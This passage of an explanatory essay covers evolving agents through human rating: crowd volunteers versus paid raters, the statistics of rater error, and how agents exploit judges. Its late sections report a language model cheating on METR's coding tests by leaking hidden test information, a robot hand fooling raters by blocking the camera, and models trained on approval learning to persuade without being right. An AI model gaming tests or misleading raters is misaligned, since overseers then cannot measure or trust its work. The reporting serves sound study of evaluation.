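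The main difficulty was that hardly anyone answered. Of more than two million evaluations shown, 28,409, or about 1.2%, drew at least one response. In all, 1,058 people typed something in the chat and 827 of them judged at least one robot. They gave an average of 38 responses each, which makes about 31,000, and one person gave 3,963, or roughly an eighth of the total. (Some of the published figures don't fit together. A pair every 30 seconds comes to about 830,000 pairs over the whole run, or 1.7 million appearances by a robot. Matthews and Bongard also write that most participants responded only once, yet they give a median of six.)

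To find out whether the robots had evolved, Matthews and Bongard compared each robot's approval with the age of its lineage. A random robot has age 1, its child has age 2, and so on. Approval is

(y − n) / (y + n),

where y is the number of approvals and n the number of disapprovals, so it runs from −1 to +1. Each child starts with no record of its own, so descendants of an old lineage should score well only if they have inherited something that viewers like. The rank correlation between age and approval was 0.126. With 8,345 robots this is very unlikely to be chance, but it is a very weak relationship. Almost 60% of the robots of age 1 received nothing but disapproval before they died, compared with 40% of those aged 3 to 23.

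Matthews and Bongard conclude that evolution did somewhat better than random search. They suggest that progress was so slight because the robots had to learn too many commands at once, and learning one may have interfered with another. In support, they found that most of the robots with enough data were good at only a few commands. The selection rule made the problem worse by adding up approvals for all the commands, so a robot that jumped well fell behind whenever the command was to stand still. Each robot also had only five hidden neurons with which to remember a command, which it received as 300 numbers per word. A larger or more attentive crowd would not have fixed either problem.

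Even so, the shortage of answers weakened the analysis. The viewers' 641 commands received an average of only about 49 responses each. Matthews and Bongard tested whether robots behaved similarly when given similar words, such as "dance" and "dancing", by checking whether a robot that beat another at one command also beat it at the other. Across all pairs of commands, similarity in meaning was unrelated to similarity in results, probably because most pairs had only one response for each command. When they kept only the pairs with more data, a correlation of at most 0.25 appeared.

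### Five cents a task

In 2013, Lehman and Miikkulainen instead paid people for judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn money by completing small online tasks. A program can post the tasks, collect the answers and pay the workers automatically, so an evolutionary algorithm can buy judgements for each generation. They evolved images and picture layouts, and proposed virtual creatures only as a future use.

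In each task, a worker saw the entire population of nine images and rated each one from 1 to 5, for a reward of $0.05. Five workers judged every generation, and each run lasted ten generations, so one run cost $2.50 in rewards. Across all the experiments, 726 workers completed 2,300 tasks, for a total of $115.

Lehman and Miikkulainen first averaged the five workers' marks, but this favoured dull images because the interesting ones divided people. For example, an image with marks of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2.6, while one with five 3s averages 3.0. The researchers therefore counted how many workers had given each image their highest mark of the nine, and gave it offspring in proportion. The first image in the example would then score two, and the second would score zero if every worker gave another image a higher mark.

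This rule works well when tastes differ, but when a task has a right answer, two enthusiastic raters out of five may be mistaken. For example, a robot hand that appears to hold an object from one angle could get top marks from the two raters who were fooled. An average would at least include the lower scores from the other three.

The first experiment tested whether a program could give the workers a better starting point. Ten runs started from random genomes, which produced simple images, and ten started from images that an earlier search had selected with a computed measure of "impressiveness". Images score higher on this measure if they have rare combinations of features such as symmetry, brightness and compressibility, on the theory that rare combinations are hard to make. New groups of ten workers then rated the favourites from the first and last generations, without being told which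 generation each image came from.

Workers rated the prepared starting images significantly higher than the random ones. Ten generations of human selection improved them further, and the results were significantly better than those of runs that began with random images. Preparation therefore meant that nobody had to be paid to look at the early failures. For walkers, a fitness function for distance could similarly breed a population that at least moves, and raters could then choose the ones that move well. But the fitness function might also remove stepping stones, such as Gruau and Quatramaran's leg-waving robots, before anyone saw them.

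The second experiment used the market to test a design decision. The networks that drew the images could use several mathematical functions, including waves for repetition and bell curves for symmetry. Lehman and Miikkulainen repeated the prepared runs with networks limited to one function. New workers rated the final images from the original networks significantly higher than those from the limited networks. A designer could compare two kinds of robot genome the same way, instead of relying on her own taste.

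In the third experiment, the workers arranged four fixed pictures on a page. The task was meant to be one that few volunteers would do for long, unlike breeding striking images, which they do for pleasure. The pictures began bunched in the upper left corner, and each mutation moved one of them. By the tenth generation, the pictures in the favourite layouts had spread over the page, and a separate group of workers rated these layouts significantly higher than the first ones.

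Lehman and Miikkulainen call this task somewhat trivial and treat it as proof that paid selection can work without enjoyment. They had no comparison run with parents chosen at random, which weakens that proof. The four pictures start in a heap, so random movements alone would tend to spread them out, and this might have pleased the raters even without selection.

### The cost of a larger run

Lehman and Miikkulainen thought the method could eventually grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 230,000 and 2.3 million tasks. At five cents each, those tasks would cost $11,500 to $115,000. But that price was for marking nine images, which a worker has to do in 12 seconds to earn $15 an hour. Watching nine walkers for ten seconds each takes a minute and a half, so five cents per task would pay only $2 an hour.

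It is therefore better to work out the cost from time and wages. Suppose a designer wants to evolve 300 agents for 100 generations, about the size of one of Sims's runs, and has five raters watch each agent for 30 seconds. The raters would make 150,000 judgements of 30,000 agents, which would take 1,250 hours and cost $18,750 at $15 an hour. The table compares this with smaller hypothetical runs.

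| Population × generations | Raters per agent | Seconds per judgement | Hours of rating | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | $17 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 | 30 | 17 | $250 |
| 300 × 100 | 1 | 30 | 250 | $3,750 |
| 300 × 100 | 5 | 30 | 1,250 | $18,750 |

How many raters each agent needs depends on how often they make mistakes. If a fifth of each generation survives unchanged, as in Sims's runs, the designer can reuse those agents' marks, which cuts the bill for the largest run to about $15,000. Rating every agent afresh in that run would cost about $9,000 at about $7.25 an hour, the US minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used for their estimate in 2017. A preference model that needed people for only 1% of the judgements would reduce the original bill to less than $200, if it were accurate enough.

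A company could afford any of these sums. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, which trained its agents by reinforcement learning, had people rate about 30,000 hours of recordings. At $15 an hour, watching them once at normal speed would cost $450,000. But $18,750 for a single run is a serious obstacle for a university group or a hobbyist, especially since researchers usually need several runs to trust a result. Lehman and Miikkulainen also point out that human judgement, unlike computers, doesn't get cheaper.

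Paying raters doesn't eliminate the wait. Each generation of the large run needs 12.5 hours of rating, which 50 people working at the same time can finish in 15 minutes. At that pace, 100 generations take 25 hours, if all 50 people are available whenever a new generation is ready. At the rate of the Twitch run, volunteers would take nearly four years to give 150,000 responses, or about half as long if each comparison counts as a judgement of both robots.

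### Volunteers or paid raters

Volunteers cost nothing per judgement, but someone has to attract them and look after them. Twitch Plays Robotics' *FAQs* describe another version of the project, in which three team members took turns answering questions in the chat from 11 to 5 every weekday, a total of 30 hours a week. At $15 an hour, that time would have cost $450 a week, enough to buy 3,600 half-minute judgements from raters paid at the same rate. The Twitch run of 2019 and 2020 collected only about 750 responses a week.

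The project also used points to keep people interested, and points can affect what people choose to do. In the version that the *FAQs* describe, viewers earned points when other people approved of robots under a command the viewers had proposed or voted for, which rewards proposing easy commands. The team partly anticipated this problem when it scored the commands themselves. A command gained points only if its approvals increased over time, so "be a robot", which any robot obeys, would score low.

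Paid workers are tempted instead to finish quickly, because they earn the same five cents whether they study the nine images or click at random. Lehman and Miikkulainen asked workers to give every image a mark rather than pick one, partly to make them think harder. This may help, but it also lengthens the task without raising the pay.

Paid raters are better for a run that has to continue. In the Twitch run, evolution paused whenever nobody typed anything, and interest in such projects can fade. The earlier live-stream experiment by Mahoor and colleagues drew reactions at about five times the monthly rate of this run, although the rules were different and viewers could react in more ways. The US government's catalogue of citizen science lists the project, *Twitch Plays Robotics*, as active but not recruiting volunteers. With paid raters, a designer can post a task whenever she needs an answer,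 as long as the price attracts someone.

Neither approach guarantees that the same people will return. Of the 620 workers who judged evolving images for Lehman and Miikkulainen, 419 did only one task and never saw the results of their choices. Only 65 did more than four. Gruau and Quatramaran followed a plan across several generations, but a stranger who sees only one can't do that unless the designer writes the plan into the instructions. The designer could instead hire a few people for the whole run, but they would get tired, and the result would depend on their tastes.

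Volunteers also expect some say in what they do. On Twitch, the freedom to invent commands probably made the stream more fun but spread viewers' answers thinly across many commands. Users of Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures, follow their own interests. Lehman and Miikkulainen recommend a market of paid raters when the designer needs a particular result, when the work is dull, or when a company wants to keep its designs private. They also suggest using paid raters to start a volunteer project. A new site has only random images to show its first visitors, so the owner could pay people to breed better ones.

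It is hard to say whom the volunteers or the paid raters represent. The Twitch run recruited viewers through a network of crowd-played games and an online forum about artificial intelligence, so they probably knew more about games and robots than most people. The most active viewer also had as much influence as hundreds of occasional ones. A designer who pays raters can limit how many tasks each person does and choose whom to invite, but only from among people who want small online jobs. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggest that these workers can stand in for a system's future users, but that is an assumption. For a children's game, a few dozen children would be better judges than 700 adults working for five cents a task.

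A newer problem with paid rating is that workers can pass the task to an AI model. This was not much of a risk in either of these experiments, which ended before models that could watch a video and give an opinion became widely available. A worker paid by the task can now earn more by letting a model answer, and the designer would then pay a person's wage for a model's opinion. If she had hired people to check an AI judge, she might conclude that people agreed with it when the agreement came from another model.

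It is hard to detect raters who let an AI model choose for them, because a click doesn't show whether a person or a model made the choice. Showing the same pair of walkers twice can expose someone who clicks at random, but a model may well give the same answer both times. The designer can supervise the raters or recruit people she knows, but either makes it harder to hire hundreds of raters at short notice, which was the market's main advantage.

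## How rater error slows selection

Even raters who do the work themselves make mistakes. They look away, misread the task or mark more strictly than the person before them, so some good agents leave no children and some bad ones do. Animal breeders face the same problem, because a cow's milk yield depends on her feed as well as her genes, and they have a formula for what it costs them. For evolved agents, the formula is

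gain = selection intensity × accuracy × spread of true quality.

The gain is how much better the chosen parents are than the average agent. Selection intensity rises when a smaller share of the agents become parents. Accuracy is the correlation between judged and true quality, and the spread is the standard deviation of true quality in the population. True quality is a matter of fact when raters judge whether a robot hand is holding a ball. For something like grace, it can mean the average mark that a very large number of careful raters from the intended audience would give.

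### Where the formula comes from

*Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of a genetics textbook, begins with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. R is the improvement in the next generation, h² is the share of measured variation that offspring inherit, and S is how far the selected parents exceed the population's average on the measured trait. If h² is 0.3 and the parents are 7 units above average, their offspring should be about 2.1 units above it.

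With agents, the rater's mark replaces the measured trait. Suppose each mark is the agent's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. True quality then accounts for a share σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) of the variation in marks, and the designer can expect the same share of any agent's lead to be real. If the selected agents lead by i standard deviations of the marks, their average lead is i√(σ_q² + σ_e²). Multiplying this by the real share gives

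gain = i × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

This is the formula above, because the accuracy of the marks is σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

Miller and Goldberg applied this reasoning to evolutionary algorithms in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (1995). They studied tournament selection, in which a program draws a few candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Their test task, like Quiroz's, was to evolve strings with as many ones as possible. The model accurately predicted how fast evolution converged across a wide range of noise levels. Miller and Goldberg returned to the subject in *Genetic Algorithms, Selection Schemes, and the Varying Effects of Noise* (1996).

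A calf gets only half of its genes from each parent, but many evolved agents are mutated copies of a single parent and start with all of its advantages. The textbook chapter treats this case as selection among clones. Clones respond to selection at least as well as other populations in one generation, but selection soon uses up the differences between them, and only mutation can create new ones. The formula gives only the gain from choosing parents, and mutation then removes some of that gain by harming many of the children.

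Because the three factors multiply, there is no gain if any of them is zero. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes such a case for agents that follow instructions in a simulated playroom. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 trials, a rater who marks only success or failure will watch about 1,000 trials before she has anything to reward. She could rank the failures instead, but the group expected early improvements to be too small to see, so it first trained its agents to imitate people.

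Late in a run, the agents become similar, so the spread in their true quality (σ_q) shrinks, but the spread in the raters' errors (σ_e) doesn't. If σ_e is 2 and σ_q falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain from picking the top-rated of 100 agents, with one rating each, falls by almost three-quarters, compared with half for a perfect judge.

### How to spend 100 ratings

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, a single rater's error has a standard deviation of 2, and the designer can collect 100 ratings. She can get one rating for each of 100 agents, or get several ratings for each of fewer agents and average them. Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance of the error by n. The table shows the expected gain from picking the top-rated agent.

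| Agents | Ratings per agent | Selection intensity | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.06 |

In the first row, the winner's mark will be about 5.6 points above average, but only 1.12 of those points are real. Five ratings per agent works best here. SIMA 2 also uses five ratings per video. The middle rows are close together, so a designer who has to guess the size of her raters' errors loses little.

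The best choice changes if evolution needs more than one parent. With ten parents, rating 100 agents once gains about 0.77, while rating 20 agents five times gains about 0.57, because half of the 20 must become parents however accurate the ratings are. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes a similar case, in which a breeder can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once gives a selection intensity of 1.75, while measuring 100 animals five times gives 0.79. Five measurements per animal can raise accuracy by a factor of at most √5, or 2.24, which would barely make up the difference.

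*Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* examined this trade-off for evolutionary algorithms and found that less accurate evaluations can sometimes make the search more efficient. Branke and Schmidt, in *Selection in the Presence of Noise*, add that noise often has much the same effect as the randomness that designers deliberately build into selection. The invented run with nine walkers has this kind of randomness because its parents are drawn by lot. A designer with unreliable raters already has some of this randomness and may not need to add more.

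A single rating can still be badly wrong about an individual. The textbook chapter simulates 20 animals whose permanent differences account for a fifth of the variation in single measurements, the same proportion as in the example with 100 ratings. One animal ranked fifth on a single measurement and second to last on the average of five measurements.

### When a computed score does better

A program can score many more agents than people can. Suppose a proxy always gives the same agent the same score, but its scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality. The best of 10,000 agents by this proxy has an expected gain of 3.85 × 0.5 = 1.93, compared with 1.39 for the best use of 100 ratings in the table. The proxy gives the larger expected gain if its correlation with true quality exceeds about 0.36. The fast score in *Panini* has a rank correlation of 0.35 with performance after training,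 which would put it just below that threshold.

The number of agents has a limited effect on the proxy's advantage. Increasing it from 100 to 10,000 raises selection intensity only from 2.51 to 3.85, whereas doubling the proxy's correlation would double the gain. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would match the raters with a little over 200 agents. The calculation assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest scorers as in the rest of the population, which is doubtful when an agent can earn a high score in an unintended way.

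The designer can use both the proxy and human raters. If the program picks the best 20 of the 10,000 agents by proxy score and raters mark each of these five times, the expected gain is about 2.7 with the same 100 ratings. The proxy supplies most of the selection intensity, and the raters correct some of its mistakes.

Speed matters as well as accuracy, since a judge who takes half as long allows twice as many generations in the same time. *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response*, an online chapter on livestock breeding, divides the gain per generation by the time between generations. Dairy breeders can judge a bull by the milk of about 50 daughters with an accuracy of 0.85, but a generation then takes six years. Predicting his value from his DNA has an accuracy of about 0.65 and shortens a generation to 2.5 years. If selection intensity and genetic spread are equal, the less accurate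 method makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Preference models and computed scores have a similar speed advantage over human raters.

### Removing error without extra ratings

Some of the error in a mark comes from the conditions of the trial. A walker may get a low mark because its terrain was rough, and the designer can remove this error by comparing agents under the same conditions. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, the breeder Gardner did this with maize in 1961. Choosing the highest-yielding plants in a whole field had achieved very little, because variation in growing conditions hid the differences between plants. He divided the field into blocks with similar conditions, chose the best plants within each block, and raised yield by about 4% a year.

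If terrain causes half of the error variance in the example, putting all the walkers on the same terrain raises the accuracy of a single rating from 0.45 to 0.58. The gain from picking the best of 100 then rises from 1.12 to 1.45 without any extra ratings. The designer can also correct for strict raters by comparing each mark with that rater's average, provided every rater sees a similar mix of agents.

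*The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* shows that when some agents get more variable marks than others, the winner can depend on the selection rule. Suppose one kind of walker gets marks averaging 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a worse but more erratic kind gets marks averaging 4 with a standard deviation of 3. If the algorithm keeps every walker with a mark above 7, about 16% of the erratic walkers survive but only 2% of the steady ones. Averaging several trials of each walker would help the steady ones, while counting top marks, as Lehman and Miikkulainen did, would tend to favour the erratic ones.

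### Error that raters share

Averaging removes only errors that differ from one rating to the next. If every rater sees a walker from the front, none can see it dragging its heel, and their average rating will be too high even with a hundred raters. Raters may also share a liking for bodies that look human, or misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

The formula for repeated measurements of an animal has a term for this kind of error. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* divides each measurement into the animal's genetic value, a permanent effect of its surroundings, and a temporary effect that changes each time. A second measurement reduces the temporary effect but leaves the permanent one, such as stunted growth from poor feeding in youth, exactly where it was. For raters, the corresponding accuracy is

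σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e²/n),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the shared error and σ_e now covers only the independent part.

Suppose that a quarter of a single rater's error variance in the example is shared, so that σ_b² is 1 and σ_e² is 3. One rating is as accurate as before, but accuracy can't rise above 0.71 however many ratings are collected. Rating 20 agents five times now gains 1.16 instead of 1.39, and the best choice in the table is now to rate 50 agents twice, which gains 1.20. Shared error therefore increases the benefit of rating more agents relative to that of collecting more ratings for each one.

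Errors that raters share can push evolution in a particular direction, whereas independent errors only slow it down. Children inherit the trait that misled the raters, just as they inherit a gait that a preference model overrates. When shared error varies as much between agents as true quality does, as in this example, half of the improvement in marks that the next generation inherits is improvement in appearance only. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem, because a shared error makes them agree more. The designer needs other evidence, such as a second camera or the simulation's record of where the feet touched the ground.

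### A game with a biased judge

A bias can do more damage than rewarding the wrong feature. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) uses game theory to show how a bias can give bad behaviour an advantage even when the judge prefers good behaviour. Mattsson studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a language model's answers, but analyses it with equations from evolutionary biology.

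In the model, a judge compares a member of one population with a member of another and divides one point between them. Each member is either aligned, meaning that it does what people want, or misaligned. If only one is aligned, it gets 1 − ε and the other gets ε, where ε allows for the judge's mistakes. If both are aligned or both are misaligned, the split depends on whether the judge favours one population. In each population, the behaviour that earns more than the average becomes more common.

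Suppose ε is 0.1. A fair judge gives two aligned members 0.5 each, and either would drop to 0.1 by misbehaving, so both populations become aligned. Now suppose the judge likes the second population's style so much that, when both members are aligned, she gives 0.05 to the first population's member and 0.95 to the second's. A member of the first population can double its share to 0.1 by misbehaving, because it then collects the points the judge awards by mistake. Misaligned behaviour spreads in the first population while the second remains aligned.

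Mattsson states the result for a judge who favours the same population just as strongly when both are misaligned, but the outcome isn't stable with the payoffs in her paper. If two misaligned members also split the point 0.05 to 0.95, the favoured population can raise its share from 0.9 to 0.95 by misbehaving too. The other population then does better by behaving well, the favoured one follows it, and the cycle starts again. The result holds if the judge splits the point evenly when both misbehave.

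The bias must also be strong enough that, when both sides behave well, the disfavoured population gets a share of the points smaller than the judge's ordinary error, ε. That share must be below a tenth when ε is 0.1 but only below three-tenths when ε is 0.3, so a careless judge needs less bias to make misbehaviour advantageous. The paper shows that this can happen but not how often, because it contains no measurements of real judges. In an ordinary evolutionary run, where all agents compete to reproduce, the disfavoured lineage might die out. The model fits better when the algorithm keeps lineages separate to preserve variety.

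### Live sessions, replays and scripts

The amount of rater error depends partly on how raters encounter the agent. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team compared several evaluation methods in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). The agents had learned by imitation, without evolution, and worked in the same simulated house as the agents the team later trained with a preference model.

In a live session, a person spends five minutes with the agent, gives it three or four instructions and judges the results. This is closest to how people would use the agent, so the team treated it as the standard for judging the other methods. Each agent needed about 2,200 sessions on average, or more than 180 hours. Scores varied between people, and even between one person's sessions. People also tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, which makes those agents look better than they are.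 In an evolving population, this would narrow the differences in score that selection depends on.

The team instead replayed recorded situations. In one recording, a player asks another to touch a particular candle with a pillow. The program replays the scene up to a chosen moment, with the agent repeating the original player's actions, and then lets the agent act for itself. A rater watches a recording of the result, skipping through it if she likes, and marks the moment when the agent succeeds or fails. The first set had 160 situations, and each agent attempted each one ten times.

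The researchers also used scripted tasks scored by a program, and measured how well the agent predicted people's recorded actions. The table compares the methods by how closely their rankings of agents matched the ranking from live sessions.

| Method | Human time for each agent | Rank correlation with live judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions | About 180 hours | Used as the standard |
| Replayed situations, judged from recordings | Less than a sixth of that for live sessions | 0.81 |
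| Scripted tasks | None, once someone has written the scoring program | 0.64 |
| Predicting human actions | None | 0.46 |

With replays, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer raters. All the agents face the same situations, much as Gardner's plants shared the same conditions within a block, so no agent scores higher because it was given easier instructions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a DeepMind follow-up, used 162 situations from sessions in which people had been asked to challenge the agent.

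The team found the automatic measures useful for spotting bad agents but too unreliable once agents were fairly good. The measures look better in the selection formula than in the table, because a correlation of 0.64, or even 0.46, is above the 0.36 that a proxy needed to beat 100 ratings. But these correlations come from a group of agents with very different abilities, including one that couldn't see. The scripts for the measures were also difficult to write, since someone had to decide, for example, exactly how high an agent must lift each object.

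Replays can't test whether an agent can hand somebody an object or hold a conversation, because no person is present after the agent takes over. A designer who cares about these abilities still needs live sessions. The method also requires a simulation that can return to an exact earlier state, which a designer who already evolves agents in simulation may be able to arrange.

### What raters get wrong

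The DeepMind researchers measured their raters' accuracy by mixing in recordings whose correct labels they already knew. The raters' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures they labelled correctly, was nearly 90%. The researchers considered the remaining error small, which it is for comparing agents over 1,600 attempts each.

Rater error is a bigger problem when selection depends on one attempt and successes are rare. Suppose 5% of the agents in an early generation succeed, and a rater correctly judges 90% of successes and 90% of failures. Only about a third of the agents she passes will have succeeded. If three equally accurate raters decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, the share rises to nearly two-thirds.

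Many of the errors may not be independent, though. The researchers reviewed 100 recordings of human players whose attempts raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them, the player really had failed, most often by not attempting the task. The other 41 involved the raters' judgement:

- 11 were plain mistakes, in which the rater marked a success as a failure.
- 15 came from strictness. Some raters rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides, for example.
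- 15 were ambiguous, often because people disagreed about the colour or number of objects.

More raters would help with the plain mistakes, but less with strictness and ambiguity if most people read the instructions in the same way. A designer could fix those two problems more easily by stating whether a fallen plant counts. The review covered only attempts marked as failures, so it does not show how often raters pass an attempt that failed. Checking raters against the known answers can also miss errors, because raters will appear accurate if the people who supply the answers share their bias.

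The right answer isn't always clear, even to the person who gave the instruction. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes a session in which one player asked another to lift the object next to the magenta table. The first player was presumably looking at a red aeroplane, but the second lifted a blue keyboard that was also beside the table. The paper counts this as a success, though a rater who knew which object the first player had in mind might not.

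### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT contests used human judgement to rank agents in the building game Minecraft on four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building a pen for village animals and building a village house. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) calls the difficulties of human evaluation an "unavoidable evil", because almost any other measure would require a formal definition of the task. It also warns that human evaluations can vary a lot. The entrants trained or programmed their agents rather than evolving them by human selection.

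To compare two agents, the organisers put both in the same starting world and asked a paid rater to watch the two videos and say which agent had done better. TrueSkill, a system Microsoft uses to rank online players, turned these answers into scores. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it estimates a hidden score for each agent from who beats whom, but it also tracks how uncertain each score is. The organisers planned to use this uncertainty to choose the most informative pairs to show next. *BEDD* (2023), which describes a set of recordings and human evaluations from BASALT, prefers TrueSkill to the Elo ratings used in chess, on the grounds that TrueSkill can handle comparisons among many algorithms.

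Ranking the entries took thousands of comparisons, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Each score still had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, two scores have to differ by about two points before the organisers can be confident which entry is better. The organisers scored each task separately and put the scores on a common scale before combining them, so that one task with widely spread scores couldn't decide the contest.

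The result also depends on what raters are asked. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), by the team that came second in a later contest, reports that raters judged which agent came closer to completing the task and how human each seemed. The organisers combined the answers, so an agent's final score doesn't show which quality earned it. The winning team had written part of its agent's behaviour by hand, using its knowledge of the tasks. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) describes an earlier team's own comparisons, which used three questions per pair of videos and scored each question separately. A designer who evolves agents could do the same and decide afterwards how much weight to give each quality.

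Evolution can make progress even if better agents are only somewhat more likely to reproduce, and a mistake in one generation can be corrected in the next. Selection therefore needs a less precise ranking than a contest, which has to identify the right winner. A designer can use far fewer comparisons per generation than BASALT used per contest, and save the careful ranking for the finalists.

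## Whether programs or people are easier to fool

Human judges can reject agents that exploit a fitness function, as Bongard's group hoped, but agents can also evolve to exploit a judge's impression. A program misses whatever it doesn't measure, even if it is obvious on the screen, and a person can miss something easy to measure because she can't see it or doesn't notice it. Neither is easier to fool in general, so a designer gains most by combining judges that miss different things.

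### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving agents or programs surprised them. In one, Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it also produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

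Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Anyone asked to pick the best jumper would have rejected these creatures at a glance. A formula that measured whichever block was lowest at each moment would also have worked, because the falling head would have kept the score low.

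When Sims first scored his walkers on their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. So he made the walkers settle before each test.

A person watching the agents would probably have missed the trick in another of the stories. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks for agents that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation, so that each agent had to learn from the reward or punishment it got for eating. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agent sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by eating every second object. A person would just have seen it eat the food and leave the poison. The researchers found the trick only by analysing the networks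 more closely, and they fixed the problem by putting the objects in random order.

People can also miss an error in the simulated physics. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded stopping the aircraft with little stress on the machine and its pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made Feldt suspicious because the problem was hard. The solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the program recorded no stress. On a screen this might have looked like an excellent landing.

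A computed score can also miss something without any agent exploiting it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers who had trained a simulated robot to do back-flips from human comparisons describe writing a reward function for the same trick. It was

r × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1w + 0.05b),

where r is the speed of backward rotation, h is height, w is roughly how hard the joints are working and b is backward speed. The function took two hours to write, and the robot did learn to flip. But the researchers found the result much less elegant than the flip they had got from under an hour of human judgements. The function contains no term for elegance.

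The stories are weak evidence of how often fitness functions fail, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being striking and left out runs in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues think that selecting for something other than what was intended is probably the most common surprise in the field. The collection also can't show that programs are easier to fool than people. Krcah discovered the somersaults because a person eventually looked at what the program had chosen. When a person does the choosing, there may be no second judge to catch her mistakes, so they are less likely to be reported.

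### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Exploited scores are still a problem in tests of the most capable AI systems. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model made by OpenAI. Although the model is not an evolved agent and was tested on software tasks, a program can misjudge its work in the same way. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

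| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

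METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gives the most cautious figure, but even that could be too high, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test may account for some of the cheating.

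### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand misled its human raters. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, but selection by the same raters would favour the same trick.

The trick works because a camera records direction but not distance. Suppose the hand is 100 centimetres from the camera and its fingers are 5 centimetres apart. A ball 6 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres behind the hand would seem to fill the gap between the fingers exactly, because 5/100 and 6/120 are both 0.05. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because they would all see the same picture.

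The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no figures for how often raters were wrong before or after the change.

A second camera at the side would have shown the 20-centimetre gap, but raters need time to check two views, and some mistakes, such as fingers that touch the ball without gripping it, look right from both. The designer could instead move a single camera to a new position for each clip. The agent could then no longer rely on a pose that looks right from only one direction, and the rater would have no extra footage to watch.

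A program with access to the simulation's data could have rejected the hand immediately, because it wasn't touching the object. But a program that checked only for contact would also accept a hand that leaned on the object. To test for a grasp, the program could check whether the object rises when the hand does.

OpenAI warns that people who don't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback. Researchers have since found that language models trained on human approval can become better at convincing people that their answers are right without being right more often.

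### Game bots that passed for people

In the BotPrize contest, people played Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooting game, against both humans and bots, which are characters controlled by programs, and tried to tell them apart. Each human and bot carried an extra gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. A bot could win the grand prize only if more than half of the tags it received were "human". The contest began in 2008, and no bot managed this until 2012, when two did.

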